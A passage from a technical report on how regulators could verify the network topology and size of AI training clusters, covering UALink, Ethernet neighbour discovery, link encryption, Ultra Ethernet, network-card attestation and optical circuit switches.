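UALink is an open alternative to NVLink. The consortium behind it, which includes AMD, Google, Intel and Microsoft, published the first specification in April 2025. A single UALink network, called a pod, can join up to 1,024 accelerators.

Its management software does much the same job as NVIDIA's fabric manager. It gives each accelerator an identifier, programs the switches' routing tables and can divide a pod into virtual pods that cannot communicate with one another. An operator can therefore regroup the accelerators without moving any cables. A verifier would have the same reasons to distrust this software's output as the fabric manager's.

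UALinkSec, the specification's optional security feature, encrypts and authenticates traffic between accelerators. When it is on, users do not need to trust the switches with their data, just as on Blackwell. Neither the encryption nor the virtual pods produce a signed list of links, so a UALink switch would need the same addition as an NVLink switch.

UALink allows different companies to make the accelerators and the switches. This could make comparisons of link records more reliable, because a flaw in one company's firmware would not let an operator falsify the records from both ends of a link. But the companies would have to agree on a record format, and the verifier would need certificates and reference values from each of them.

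A pod of 1,024 accelerators would be nearly as large as the whole example cluster, so a verifier that collected evidence only from InfiniBand or Ethernet switches could miss almost every link between the accelerators.

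## Ethernet switches and fabric controllers

Ethernet is the main alternative to InfiniBand for joining racks into a cluster, and it has no equivalent of the subnet manager. Each switch gets the information it needs by exchanging messages with neighbouring devices, and a central controller is optional. An operator could therefore connect an undeclared rack without any single program having to record it. However, most Ethernet switches can keep a list of their neighbours, and a verifier would want them to sign that list.

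For comparison, suppose the example cluster had used Ethernet switches with the same port count and wiring, still with 16 leaves, 8 spines and 2,304 links.

### How an Ethernet network learns its layout

Switches usually discover their neighbours with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). According to Juniper's *LLDP Overview*, this standard replaced several protocols that manufacturers had written for their own equipment. Each device sends a short message out of every port, by default every 30 seconds. The message identifies the device and the port and gives a lifetime, usually two minutes. The receiver does not reply, but it stores these details and deletes them if no new message arrives within the lifetime.

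If spine 1 sends a message from port 21 and leaf 3 receives it on port 75, leaf 3 lists "spine 1, port 21" as its neighbour on port 75. Spine 1 makes the matching entry when leaf 3's message arrives. If the network cards also run LLDP, the cluster holds 4,608 entries, two for each link.

A device that sends no LLDP messages can still exchange traffic, so a verifier would have to investigate every live port with no listed neighbour. Ordinary security advice makes such ports common. Tenable's *3.4.1 Configure LLDP*, a rule for Cisco's data centre switches, warns that LLDP reveals software versions. It recommends a receive-only setting on links to other people's equipment. With that setting, the switch would still list the server, but the server would no longer list the switch. For cloud companies whose customers control most of the servers, the rule recommends turning LLDP off.

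Routing protocols provide some of the same information. In many large data centres, each switch exchanges routes with the switches directly connected to it using BGP, the protocol that connects networks on the internet. BGP shares address ranges rather than a list of links. A spine might hold only one range for each leaf, so its 16 routes could be identical whether the operator had attached 12 racks or all 16. InfiniBand forwarding tables reveal more because they have an entry for every destination.

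Newer protocols such as BGP-SPF spread the list of links, so every switch can calculate routes from a full map. *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness* (Bush, Austein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to collect the data these protocols need. To alter the map afterwards, an operator would have to edit all 24 copies, but a false announcement from one switch would reach every copy automatically.

Management software then gathers the switches' records, traditionally by polling. Palo Alto Networks' *LLDP Overview* describes neighbour data that stays in a database on the device until software reads it over SNMP, an old protocol for querying network equipment. With streamed telemetry, a collector subscribes once and the switch sends each change as it happens. The connection can be encrypted, which lets the collector confirm which switch the data came from, but the collector cannot prove this to anyone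 else unless the data itself is signed.

A fabric controller uses the collected records to check the network against a plan:

1. The operator describes the intended design, including which port connects to which.
2. The controller generates settings for each switch and installs them.
3. The switches report their neighbours, port states and routes.
4. The controller compares the reports with the design and raises an alert for any missing, extra or misplaced link.

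Cisco's Nexus Dashboard and Arista's CloudVision are commercial controllers of this kind. As evidence of topology, they have the same weakness as NVIDIA's UFM, because the operator runs the program and writes the plan. They can also miss equipment that an InfiniBand manager would detect, because Ethernet switches keep forwarding traffic without a controller.

An Ethernet switch can stream data to several collectors at once, so an outside verifier could run its own collector with a read-only account on each switch, without interfering with the operator's controller. With InfiniBand, the verifier might need keys that also allow it to change the network. In either case, the data would still come from software that the operator administers.

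### What large Ethernet clusters look like

xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 100,000 H100 GPUs on an Ethernet network. NVIDIA reported in 2024 that xAI was doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. NVIDIA made the GPUs, the SN5600 switches, the Spectrum-4 chips inside the switches and the BlueField-3 network cards, while Supermicro and Dell supplied the racks. Each eight-GPU server has eight cards on the scale-out network and a ninth on a separate Ethernet network.

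The scale-out network has three layers of switches, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess*. An SN5600 can provide 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second, the speed of the cards in Colossus. If the first 100,000 GPUs had full bandwidth throughout, the network would need:

- 1,563 leaf switches, each with 64 ports for GPUs and 64 for the layer above
- 1,563 switches in the middle layer
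- 782 switches in the top layer

That makes about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links. A verifier would receive 600,000 link records, roughly 60 megabytes at 100 bytes each, so data volume would not be an obstacle even at this size. Getting a trustworthy signature from each switch would be much harder, and in this cluster every signature would depend on NVIDIA.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each, according to *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026), which summarises a paper by Meta's engineers. One cluster used InfiniBand, and the other used RoCE, which carries InfiniBand's direct memory transfers over Ethernet. A verifier would therefore need two ways of checking topology for this one company. Meta also designs some of its own switches and writes their operating system, FBOSS, so the company under inspection would supply the reference values for those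 switches.

IBM's Vela cluster also uses RoCE. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a proprietary controller that manages an overlay, a virtual network running on top of the physical one. As with NVLink partitions, such a controller can regroup servers without anyone moving a cable, so a verifier would still need the switches' neighbour lists to find out the physical wiring.

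*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese cluster that its builders call the only one of the world's top 100 supercomputers with a fully open Ethernet stack. Outsiders could inspect its network software, unlike that of a proprietary controller such as IBM's.

Recent designs complicate the count further by dividing the network into planes, parallel networks that each carry part of every card's traffic. NVIDIA claims this reduces the number of switches by a factor of 1.7. A verifier that checked only one plane could find every declared GPU and miss an undeclared rack attached to another plane.

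### Why neighbour messages are easy to fake

An LLDP message carries no signature, so any device can send one containing another device's name. The protocol is meant to help operators manage their own equipment, and an operator normally has no reason to deceive itself. Adding a signature would not be enough, because messages travel one way. The receiver never sends a nonce, so somebody could replay an old signed message.

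The security company SecHard describes two ways to make a controller record a false link between two switches. In a spoofing attack, the attacker forges neighbour-discovery messages. In a forwarding attack, the attacker passes genuine messages between two switches that are not directly connected, so each lists the other as its neighbour. Signing the messages would stop spoofing but not forwarding.

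Switches can also forward LLDP messages by accident. They are supposed to absorb these messages, but *When Switches Flood LLDP Traffic* (2025) reports a data centre in which Cisco switches forwarded them between servers. To the servers, the whole network looked like a single hub. The servers negotiated traffic settings with one another instead of with the nearest switch, which sometimes caused network cards to reset. An operator could deliberately use the same behaviour to hide an undeclared switch in the middle of a cable. The switch would be missing from both neighbours' lists if it forwarded their messages and sent none of its own.

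### Certificates on every link

Three standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could together authenticate the device at each end of a cable. 802.1AR defines the factory identity certificate that many switches already carry. 802.1X keeps a port closed until the device attached to it has proved its identity. MACsec encrypts the traffic on a single link. On a new link they would work as follows:

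1. When the cable goes live, the port passes only authentication messages.
2. The two devices exchange their 802.1AR certificates, and each signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key.
3. An authentication server checks the certificates and instructs the switch to open the port or keep it closed.
4. The two devices derive a shared key from the exchange.
5. MACsec uses keys based on this shared key to encrypt each frame, the unit in which Ethernet sends data, and adds a code that reveals any change.

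A copied name would then be useless without the private key. A hidden switch on the cable could forward frames but could not read them or insert its own.

An outside verifier gains less, because most of the proof stays with the two devices. Both hold the same MACsec key, so either could have produced any frame the verifier later examined. The signatures from step 2 are better evidence, since anyone with the maker's root certificate can check them. A switch could save these signatures and include them in its topology statement, although 802.1X does not require this.

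The operator also runs the authentication server and can approve any certificate. On a server, ordinary software often performs the authentication exchange, so the operator could complete it with a genuine certificate and then give the resulting key to an undeclared device. To prevent this, the network card's firmware would have to perform the exchange and keep the key.

Even a correctly working 802.1X port can briefly mislead a verifier. According to *Configuring for Network Management Applications*, an old HP switch manual on ManualsLib, a port exchanges no LLDP messages with an unauthorised device. The previous neighbour's details remain in the switch's LLDP table, so a blocked port can still appear to be connected to a declared server.

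### Whether AI clusters use link encryption

There is little public evidence that AI companies run MACsec on the links between their GPUs. Suppliers treat it as one option among several. Broadcom (2026), which makes the chips in many Ethernet switches, lists it for AI networks alongside methods that encrypt traffic end to end. Rambus, which sells designs for encryption hardware, expects some network cards to omit it and others to include it only "if required".

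Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article promoting Rambus's products, explains the main objection, which is that each switch decrypts the traffic before sending it on, so a customer has to trust every device along the path. *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, also from Semiconductor Engineering, adds that AI data centres need to separate many users' jobs on the same network, which older security methods struggle to do.

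MACsec is useful to a topology verifier because it involves every switch, authenticating the two devices that each cable connects. End-to-end encryption authenticates only the sender and receiver.

MACsec would use little bandwidth, because it adds at most 32 bytes to each frame, or less than 1% for the 4,096-byte packets common in RoCE. The hardware burden is greater, because every port needs an encryption engine that keeps up with 800 gigabits per second. A message between GPUs on different leaves crosses four links, so the network encrypts and decrypts it four times, or six times in a three-layer network like Colossus. The operator would also have to manage certificates for 1,176 switches and cards in the example cluster.

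Using 802.1X without MACsec would avoid nearly all of this, because devices authenticate only when a link comes up and when they repeat the check. But once the port was open, another device on the same cable could send frames under the authenticated device's address. An operator could do this easily, so 802.1X alone would mainly help a verifier catch wiring errors and careless concealment.

*Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness Signing* (Bush et al., 2024) proposes adding authentication to neighbour discovery. The protocol's opening message can contain a public key and certificate, with signatures on the messages that follow. A verifier could keep those messages and check them later, so this is the closest proposal to a signed neighbour list for Ethernet. Bush et al. merged the text into their main discovery draft, which expired in November 2025.

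A newer draft takes a different approach. Bush, Housley and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery*, propose that each device broadcast a greeting, after which a neighbour opens a connection to exchange addresses. The connection can use TLS, the protocol that secures websites, but the messages no longer carry signatures. The draft offers four settings:

| Setting | What it establishes about the device accepting the connection |
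|---|---|
| No encryption | Nothing |
| Self-signed certificate | It is the same device as last time |
| Certificate from a trusted authority | The authority vouches for it |
| Trusted certificate containing its IP address | The authority also vouches for its address |

None of the four settings covers the device that opens the connection, so on their own they would identify only one end of the link. By default, the draft also checks that a greeting has not passed through a router, but this would not detect a switch that forwards frames without routing them.

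### What Ultra Ethernet provides

Ultra Ethernet is a standard for AI and scientific computing networks. Companies including AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta and Microsoft announced the project in July 2023. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025 and had reached version 1.0.3 by July 2026.

Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who wrote the Ultra Ethernet specification, describe its optional security layer in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). The layer encrypts and authenticates traffic between network cards. The cards belong to a secure domain, a group that shares one secret key. A key manager gives each card the key, replaces it periodically and controls which cards join or leave. The cards use AES-GCM, a common encryption method, with 256-bit keys.

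A shared key proves that a sender belongs to the group but not which member it is. In the mode intended for distributed computing, each card encrypts with a key calculated from the group's key and its own address. Every member can repeat that calculation, so any member could impersonate another. A card's record of the addresses it exchanged traffic with would therefore be weak evidence of which devices were present.

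The security layer also leaves out the switches, which Hoefler and colleagues treat as untrusted. The switches forward encrypted packets, and their congestion marks are not authenticated. As with encrypted NVLink, customers therefore have little reason to demand attestation from the switches.

Network cards cannot report the routes their packets took. An Ultra Ethernet card attaches a number to each packet, and each switch uses that number, with other fields, to pick one of several equally good routes. The card can change the number to try another route but cannot choose one directly. In the example cluster, two GPUs on different leaves have 648 possible routes between them, because a packet can take any of 72 links up from the first leaf and then any of 9 links down from the spine it reaches.

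The Ultra Ethernet specification has no chapter on topology verification. The full table of contents in the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) lists a trust model, rules for joining secure domains and a key database. No heading mentions device certificates or attestation, and none of the changes in version 1.0.3 concerns either.

Two parts of the specification could still help a verifier. Ultra Ethernet extends LLDP so that neighbouring devices can agree on optional features, such as resending damaged frames over a single link. Operators who rely on this negotiation would have to leave LLDP on. The consortium also defines YANG models for the new messages, and the draft by Lopez and colleagues on signing YANG data could in principle cover them.

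The key manager is also useful because it must track which cards hold the key. Its records therefore show which GPUs can exchange encrypted traffic, however the operator has cabled them. If the key manager ran as attested software and released the key only to cards with factory certificates, a regulator could use its membership list to check a declared cluster size. This would work only if the cards blocked all traffic outside the domain. Otherwise an operator could train on undeclared GPUs without encryption, since the security layer is optional.

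Any addition to the link layer would probably involve the IEEE group responsible for LLDP, 802.1X and MACsec. Cooperation between that group and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium was at an early stage in November 2025, when the consortium promised to send the group details of its link-layer work (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025).

### Whether several makers are better than one

Ethernet lets an operator buy network cards, leaves and spines from different companies. As with UALink, a single flaw is then less likely to let the operator falsify the records from both ends of a link. The benefit depends on where the makers meet:

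| Network cards | Leaves | Spines | Links joining two makers' equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | 0 of 2,304 |
| NVIDIA | Arista | Arista | 1,152 of 2,304 |
| NVIDIA | Arista | Cisco | 2,304 of 2,304 |

Switches from different brands are not always independent, however. Several switch makers use Broadcom's chips, and several support SONiC, the open-source switch operating system that Microsoft started. A flaw in either could affect both ends of a link between two brands of switch.

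Mixing equipment from several makers may also reduce performance. Fierce Sensors reported NVIDIA's claim that congestion control in Colossus kept data throughput at 95%, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. The figures come from a company that sells cards and switches together, but they show why a customer might buy everything from one supplier. Ultra Ethernet is partly an attempt to achieve similar performance with equipment from many makers.

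Checking equipment from different makers would take more work. LLDP standardizes the basic message but allows several kinds of identifier. One switch may identify itself by a hardware address and another by a name, and port names differ between operating systems. A verifier would have to translate these to match the two ends of a link. It would also need each maker's root certificate, a way to read each maker's attestation reports, and reference values for every software version in use. A regulator could reduce this work by accepting only certain models and versions, but that would exclude smaller suppliers.

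Reference values are especially important for SONiC because an operator can modify its source code and install their own version. Comparing the switch's measurements with published reference values would reveal a modified LLDP program only if the measurements covered containers, since the program runs in one. The TPM procedure in RFC 9683 does not consider containers. Even then, an administrator could still edit the database on the switch where the program records each neighbour, and could do so while the switch runs.

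A verifier can at least read the open-source code to confirm how it fills in the neighbour list and, as with OpenSM, build it to calculate the expected hash. This works only if the same code always builds to the same output and the operator runs a version the verifier has reviewed. Large operators often maintain their own versions and change them frequently, so they would have to submit each one for review before installing it or accept that the verifier would treat the switch's neighbour list as unsupported.

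## Smart NICs and DPUs as witnesses at each server

Each link between a leaf switch and a GPU's network card needs a record from both ends, so the card has to supply one. A card can also report on more than its own cable, because all the data that a GPU sends to other racks over the scale-out network passes through a card. A smart NIC processes some of this traffic itself, and a DPU also runs programs that its administrator installs.

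NVIDIA makes both types. The ConnectX-8 is the 800-gigabit NIC in the example cluster's racks, and the BlueField-3 is a DPU that many operators use for storage and management traffic.

### What a card can report

| Where the card gets information | What it has | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server side | PCIe addresses that it reads and writes | A block of one GPU's memory | An address does not identify the GPU |
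| Its own port | State, speed and traffic counters | Up, 800 gigabits per second | No information about the far end |
| Neighbouring switch | The switch's name and port, from LLDP or a one-hop InfiniBand query | Leaf 3, port 10 | Another device could send a copied name |
| Remote cards | The network address of each card it exchanges data with | Up to 1,151 declared cards | An address is not a key |

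The list of remote cards is the most useful addition to the switch records. A leaf switch in the example cluster records only its 72 cards and its spines, but a card that exchanges data with a server behind another leaf must store that server's address. If declared GPUs train together with an undeclared rack, some declared cards will hold addresses missing from the operator's declaration.

A verifier would need reports from nearly all the cards to find those addresses. GPUs often combine gradients around a ring, in which each GPU exchanges data only with its two neighbours. If an operator placed 288 undeclared GPUs next to one another in a ring with the 1,152 declared ones, only two declared cards would exchange data with undeclared ones. A verifier that read 115 declared cards at random, about 10% of them, would miss both 81% of the time.

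An operator could avoid even those two records by making a declared server relay the traffic. The GPU's network card would then list only declared addresses, while the server passed the gradients on through its DPU or a maintenance port. The lists also need protection before anyone signs them, because network cards usually keep part of their connection data in the server's main memory, which the operator controls.

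### An identity that depends on the firmware

Both NVIDIA cards prove their identity with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops the TPM standard. A DICE signing key depends on the firmware, whereas a TPM's attestation key stays the same whatever software the switch runs.

The chip starts with a secret that later software cannot read. Before running the first piece of firmware, it combines the secret with a hash of that firmware:

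s₁ = H(s₀ ‖ m₁)

Here s₀ is the chip's own secret, m₁ is the hash of the firmware, and s₁ is a new secret used to derive the firmware's key pair. The same step repeats for the next piece of firmware. If someone alters the firmware, m₁ changes and the chip derives a different key, so the altered version cannot sign with the approved version's key.

According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, the card's certificate chain has six levels:

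1. **L1 to L3** come with the card's firmware image.
2. **L4** comes from the factory, and the card keeps it in write-protected memory.
3. **L5** is new at each start. It contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of replaceable firmware.
4. **L6** is also new at each start and contains a hash of the firmware that the card is running. Its private key signs the measurements.

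NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same chain for the DPU. A verifier counting cards should probably count L4 certificates, because a firmware update changes the certificates below them in the chain.

Customers can load their own certificate chains into spare slots on both cards. As with owner-installed keys on a switch, an outsider should accept only the maker's chain, which is in slot 0.

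### Which parts the reports cover

After checking the certificates, the verifier requests the card's measurements over SPDM, the protocol that the roots of trust in NVLink switch trays also use. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists 20 entries in the newest format, and NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11.

| Part of the card | ConnectX-8 | BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security controller firmware | Hash, with reference value | Hash, with reference value |
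| Network firmware | Hash, with reference value | Hash, with reference value |
| Firmware for the DPU's own Arm processors | Not applicable | Hash, with reference value |
| Settings | Four hashes of firmware settings, with reference values | Four hashes of security settings, without reference values |
| Protection against old firmware | Minimum versions, without reference value | Two hashes, without reference values |
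| Debug access | Flags that should all be clear | Nothing listed |
| Operating system and programs on the Arm processors | Not applicable | Nothing listed |
| Ports, neighbours and remote cards | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

Neither card signs anything about topology. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* shows no change in the next generation.

A BlueField-3 can run software that watches the network, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) includes a telemetry service among the programs that operators can install. None of the 11 measurements is meant to cover such a program, so an operator could replace it unnoticed, as on a switch. The card's network firmware would be a safer source for a list of neighbours, because the card already measures it.

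A BlueField-3 also needs two reports because NVIDIA divides the DPU between an internal root of trust, which covers the Arm processors and the network section, and an external one, which covers the DPU's own management controller. The BlueField-3 measurements are a recent feature. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's attestation document listed them as coming "in a future release", but NVIDIA has since removed that note.

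The ConnectX-8's signed debug flags are a useful precedent for signed link records. They show whether the card is using special debugging firmware permissions and whether anyone has applied such permissions since the last reset. A similar flag could show whether the card's port has gone down since the last reset.

The report format also has room for a link record. Under the older SPDM 1.1, a ConnectX-8 sends 31 empty reserved entries. NVIDIA lets the card sign values that have no reference value, such as a hash of hardware settings that differ from card to card. A neighbour's identity could go in the same group, and the verifier would compare it with the switch's record.

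### Reference values in CoRIM files

NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements in files that follow the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a format the Internet Engineering Task Force is still drafting. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, each file contains one or more modules of reference values for a device's hardware and firmware. The BlueField-3, for example, has separate modules for its network section and for the rest of the chip.

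The format allows both signed and unsigned files. An outsider should require a signed one, because an operator could otherwise supply a file that matches its own altered firmware. NVIDIA's files follow the sixth draft of the format, which NVIDIA warns may change, so a verifier would have to update its software when the standard is final.

NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that the files include only measurements that affect a device's security. The files cover 17 of the ConnectX-8's 20 entries but only five of the BlueField-3's 11. For the BlueField-3's other six, a verifier could store the values from its first reading and investigate if they change. That would detect later tampering, but not a card that the operator had reconfigured before the first reading.

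A regulator could write its own verifier, because NVIDIA supports outside verifiers and publishes the files for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA would still certify the cards' keys and supply the hashes.

### The gap between the port and the GPU

If all 1,152 cards in the example cluster pass these checks and their records match the leaf switches' records, the verifier has confirmed 1,152 links to network cards. It still has no evidence of how many GPUs, or which ones, are behind those cards.

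Several GPUs in a server can share one card. If the operator put two GPUs behind each card, the same 1,152 ports would serve 2,304 GPUs, each with 400 gigabits per second. The operator could also keep 1,152 declared GPUs switched on in another room to sign reports, while the cards served undeclared accelerators. Neither scheme would change the scale-out records.

A signed link between each card and its GPU would close this gap, and there are several ways to try to produce one.

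The verifier could send the same nonce to a GPU and the card that supposedly serves it, and both can already respond. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* describes the driver passing the request to the GPU, which returns signed SPDM measurements.

Matching nonces do not prove that the devices share a server, because the operator can forward the two requests to different rooms, as it can with requests to switch trays. A time limit would not help much, because a GPU one kilometre away adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, and signing the report probably takes much longer.

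*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combined attestation result for a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it. The format treats matching nonces and binding as separate facts. It can hold a common nonce, and a separate, optional field records whether the parts are "provably bound to each other", with the values true, false and unknown.

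The draft, from employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, does not cover network cards. It assumes that the hardware stays the same after the virtual machine starts and that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. Large training runs depend on that sharing, so a regulator could use the draft's format but would need different assumptions.

**PCIe device authentication.** The PCIe standard lets a server's processor request a device's certificate over the connection that carries its data, then encrypt that connection with keys from the same exchange. If a confidential virtual machine did this with both the GPU and the network card, it could include a hash of the two certificates in its signed report. Intel's report has 64 bytes free for such data, enough for one SHA-512 hash. The verifier would learn that attested software had a secure connection to both devices.

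This is much stronger than a shared nonce, because a relay would have to carry the encrypted PCIe traffic and not just one short message. The same software could list every other device on the server's PCIe connections, which would reveal a second network card or an undeclared GPU.

The drawback is that the operator has to run confidential virtual machines. Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's existing mode for eight-GPU servers, doesn't allow the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that training needs. Attestation requests also reach the cards by a different route today. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the ConnectX and BlueField-3 cards as supporting requests over a protocol for management messages inside a server. These requests would normally come from the server's management controller, which the operator runs.

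A manufacturer could solder the GPU and its network card to the same board and record both serial numbers in a certificate at the factory. An operator who wanted to separate them would have to rework the boards. This is practical for a few servers, but for hundreds it would be slow and would damage expensive equipment.

Whether a board is good enough depends on whom the verifier distrusts. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) treats everything outside a chip's package as untrusted, including connectors, cables and the copper traces on circuit boards. Google adopted this rule because its technicians can reach the machines. A regulator has more reason to follow the rule, since it has to consider that the whole company might be dishonest, not just one employee.

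Building network ports into the accelerator lets a switch cable lead directly to it, with no separate card in between. Intel's Gaudi accelerators have Ethernet ports on the chip, while NVIDIA's GPUs use a separate card for the scale-out network.

A test load might confirm that a GPU is connected to the card in its server, even though the two are separate chips, without requiring new boards. The verifier would give the GPU a random seed, the GPU would generate a long stream of data from it and send the data out through the card, and the card would sign a hash of what passed. An operator using a GPU in another room would need an extra 800-gigabit link to get the data to the card in time. The card would need new firmware, and a verifier could run the test only occasionally because it would interrupt training.

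### Cards that belong to the cloud provider

When a company rents servers, the cloud provider often owns the network cards and the tenant cannot control them, which makes the cards good witnesses about the tenant. If a regulator wants to check how many servers an AI developer used for a training run, the provider's cards hold most of the information, and the developer cannot edit it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs the cards in its Nitro System. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, these cards handle all of a server's access to the outside network, even when a customer rents the whole machine. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. It checks its own software before starting the server's main processors, and AWS removes the machine from service if the check finds a change.

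Google's Titanium system has a similar role. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that Google puts its security chips in servers, network equipment and other devices so that it can identify and measure them. Microsoft's counterpart is Azure Boost, which moves network and storage work from the main processor to Microsoft's own hardware.

The evidence is much weaker when the provider is the party under inspection. This would be common, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models. AWS designs the Nitro chips, writes and signs the firmware, and can replace it while the cards are running. It would be attester, supplier of reference values and operator at once, and an outsider would have to trust AWS that the firmware reported every connection.

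AWS does offer some outside assurance. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) dismisses claims without assurance as "veneer security" and quotes an independent review by the security company NCC Group as finding no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's security claims.

Those claims concern whether AWS staff can read customers' data, not whether the cards report the network correctly. The review was also a 2023 study of the design, so it could not show what firmware a particular card is running now. AWS added attestation for its rented servers in 2025, but Wilson describes it as a way to validate the software on the customer's server, which is separate from the card's firmware.

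An outsider may be able to verify slightly more about Google's cards. Google's A3 Ultra machines send GPU traffic through the Titanium ML network adapter at up to 3.2 terabits per second, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). TechRepublic's *Google Cloud Expands AI Infrastructure With Sixth-Gen TPUs* lists NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 hardware as part of the same machines. If the adapter contains a ConnectX-7 with NVIDIA's certificates intact, NVIDIA could vouch for the firmware that handles Google's traffic. Google would still decide whether an outsider could request the firmware report.

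NVIDIA now sells cloud providers a comparable system called BlueField Astra for its Vera Rubin racks. A BlueField-4 DPU in each compute tray connects directly to the tray's ConnectX-9 cards, and NVIDIA claims that the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the tray "for the first time". The provider sets the network rules through the DPU, and the tenant cannot change or inspect them.

| Card | Who designs the chip | Who controls its software | Evidence about the provider |
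|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS | AWS | Outside review of the design |
| Google Titanium ML adapter | Google, apparently with NVIDIA parts | Google | Possibly NVIDIA's signature on the network firmware |
| BlueField-4 with Astra | NVIDIA | The cloud provider | NVIDIA's signature on the firmware |

Astra is the best of these for checking a provider because NVIDIA, not the provider, certifies the chip. The provider still writes or chooses the DPU's programs, including any that would report the topology, so the measurements would have to cover those programs.

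Attestation support for the BlueField-4 is incomplete for now. A June 2026 NVIDIA datasheet lists SPDM attestation as a feature, but the device is missing from NVIDIA's list of those with published CoRIM files. A verifier could request a signed report but might have no reference values to compare it with.

The phrase "all network traffic" also overstates the DPU's access to InfiniBand traffic. According to WWT, a company that installs NVIDIA systems, InfiniBand training traffic goes through the ConnectX-9 cards, not through the BlueField-4. NVIDIA's monitoring software on the DPU can still collect some details about this traffic by reading parts of the server's kernel memory. An operator that administers the server can alter that memory, so such a record would be much weaker evidence than one from the ConnectX-9.

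### As many signers as GPUs

The example cluster's scale-out network has 24 switches and 1,152 network cards, so attesting the cards involves 48 times as many signers as attesting the switches. If each compute tray also has one BlueField-3 with its two roots of trust, the 288 DPUs add another 576 reports.

The values in a ConnectX-8's report take up less than a kilobyte, or about a megabyte for all 1,152 cards before certificates. Administration would be a larger burden than the data. The requests would go through 288 management controllers, and the verifier would have to match each replacement card's new certificate to a repair record. If 3% of the cards failed in a year, there would be about 35 replacements.

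Collecting a report from every smart NIC or DPU takes as many reports as collecting one from every GPU, and the GPU is the device a regulator wants to count. The case for including the cards therefore depends on what they can do at the point where traffic leaves the server.

One such task is counting traffic. Each card could keep a signed total of the bytes it sent and received, which could be checked against the leaf switch's counters. But totals alone would not expose an undeclared rack. Hidden GPUs in a gradient ring receive about as much data as they send, so the declared cards' totals would still balance. The cards would have to count bytes separately for each remote address, and even then a relay inside a declared server would hide the final destination.

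Encryption is more useful than recording alone because it lets a card refuse traffic. AWS already encrypts all traffic on its private networks between servers with compatible Nitro Cards. It keeps the keys in the cards' protected memory, where neither its staff nor its customers can read them. The BlueField-4 has hardware for three common encryption protocols. Giving keys only to declared cards would shut out an undeclared rack, as in an Ultra Ethernet secure domain, if attested firmware blocked unencrypted traffic.

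The data would still be unencrypted between the GPU and its network card, so an operator could attach undeclared accelerators behind a card that holds a valid key. Encrypting inside the accelerators, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would remove this weakness, but every accelerator would need suitable hardware. Some network cards, by contrast, can already encrypt at full speed.

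## Optical circuit switches and links that can be moved

An optical circuit switch lets software change connections that a technician would otherwise have to move by hand. It redirects light between fibres without reading the data the light carries, so an operator can rewire a cluster in seconds without unplugging any cables. A signed topology statement can therefore go out of date minutes after a verifier receives it.

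Google has the longest public record of using these switches. It uses them to connect its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and its engineers have published detailed accounts of this work.

### How light gets from one fibre to another

Google's switch, Palomar, has 136 fibre ports on each of two sides, called north and south. Urata, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mission Apollo*, describe how it makes a connection:

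1. The switch's processor receives a command to connect one north port to one south port.
2. It looks up the voltages for that pair. Google measures the best voltages for all 18,496 possible pairs before a switch goes into use.
3. The voltages tilt two tiny mirrors, which send the light from the north fibre into the south fibre.
4. Cameras watch a separate beam reflected from the mirrors, and the switch adjusts them until it loses as little light as possible.

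An optical circuit switch does not read packets, so it can serve several generations of equipment at different speeds and adds almost no delay, compared with tens or hundreds of nanoseconds for a packet switch.

Neighbour messages such as LLDP also pass through the optical switch as light, so the devices at the two ends list each other as neighbours and neither lists the switch. Encrypting the link would not reveal the switch either, because it doesn't need to read or change the traffic.

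Urata and colleagues compare Palomar's method, tilting mirrors, with the alternatives:

| Method | Ports per side | Time to switch | Keeps its connections without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting mirrors | 320 | Milliseconds | No |
| A robot that moves plugs | 1,008 | Minutes per connection | Yes |
| Piezoelectric actuators | 384 | Milliseconds | No |
| Light guided inside a chip | 16 | Milliseconds | No |
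| Steering by wavelength | 100 | Nanoseconds | Yes |

### How Google divides a TPU pod

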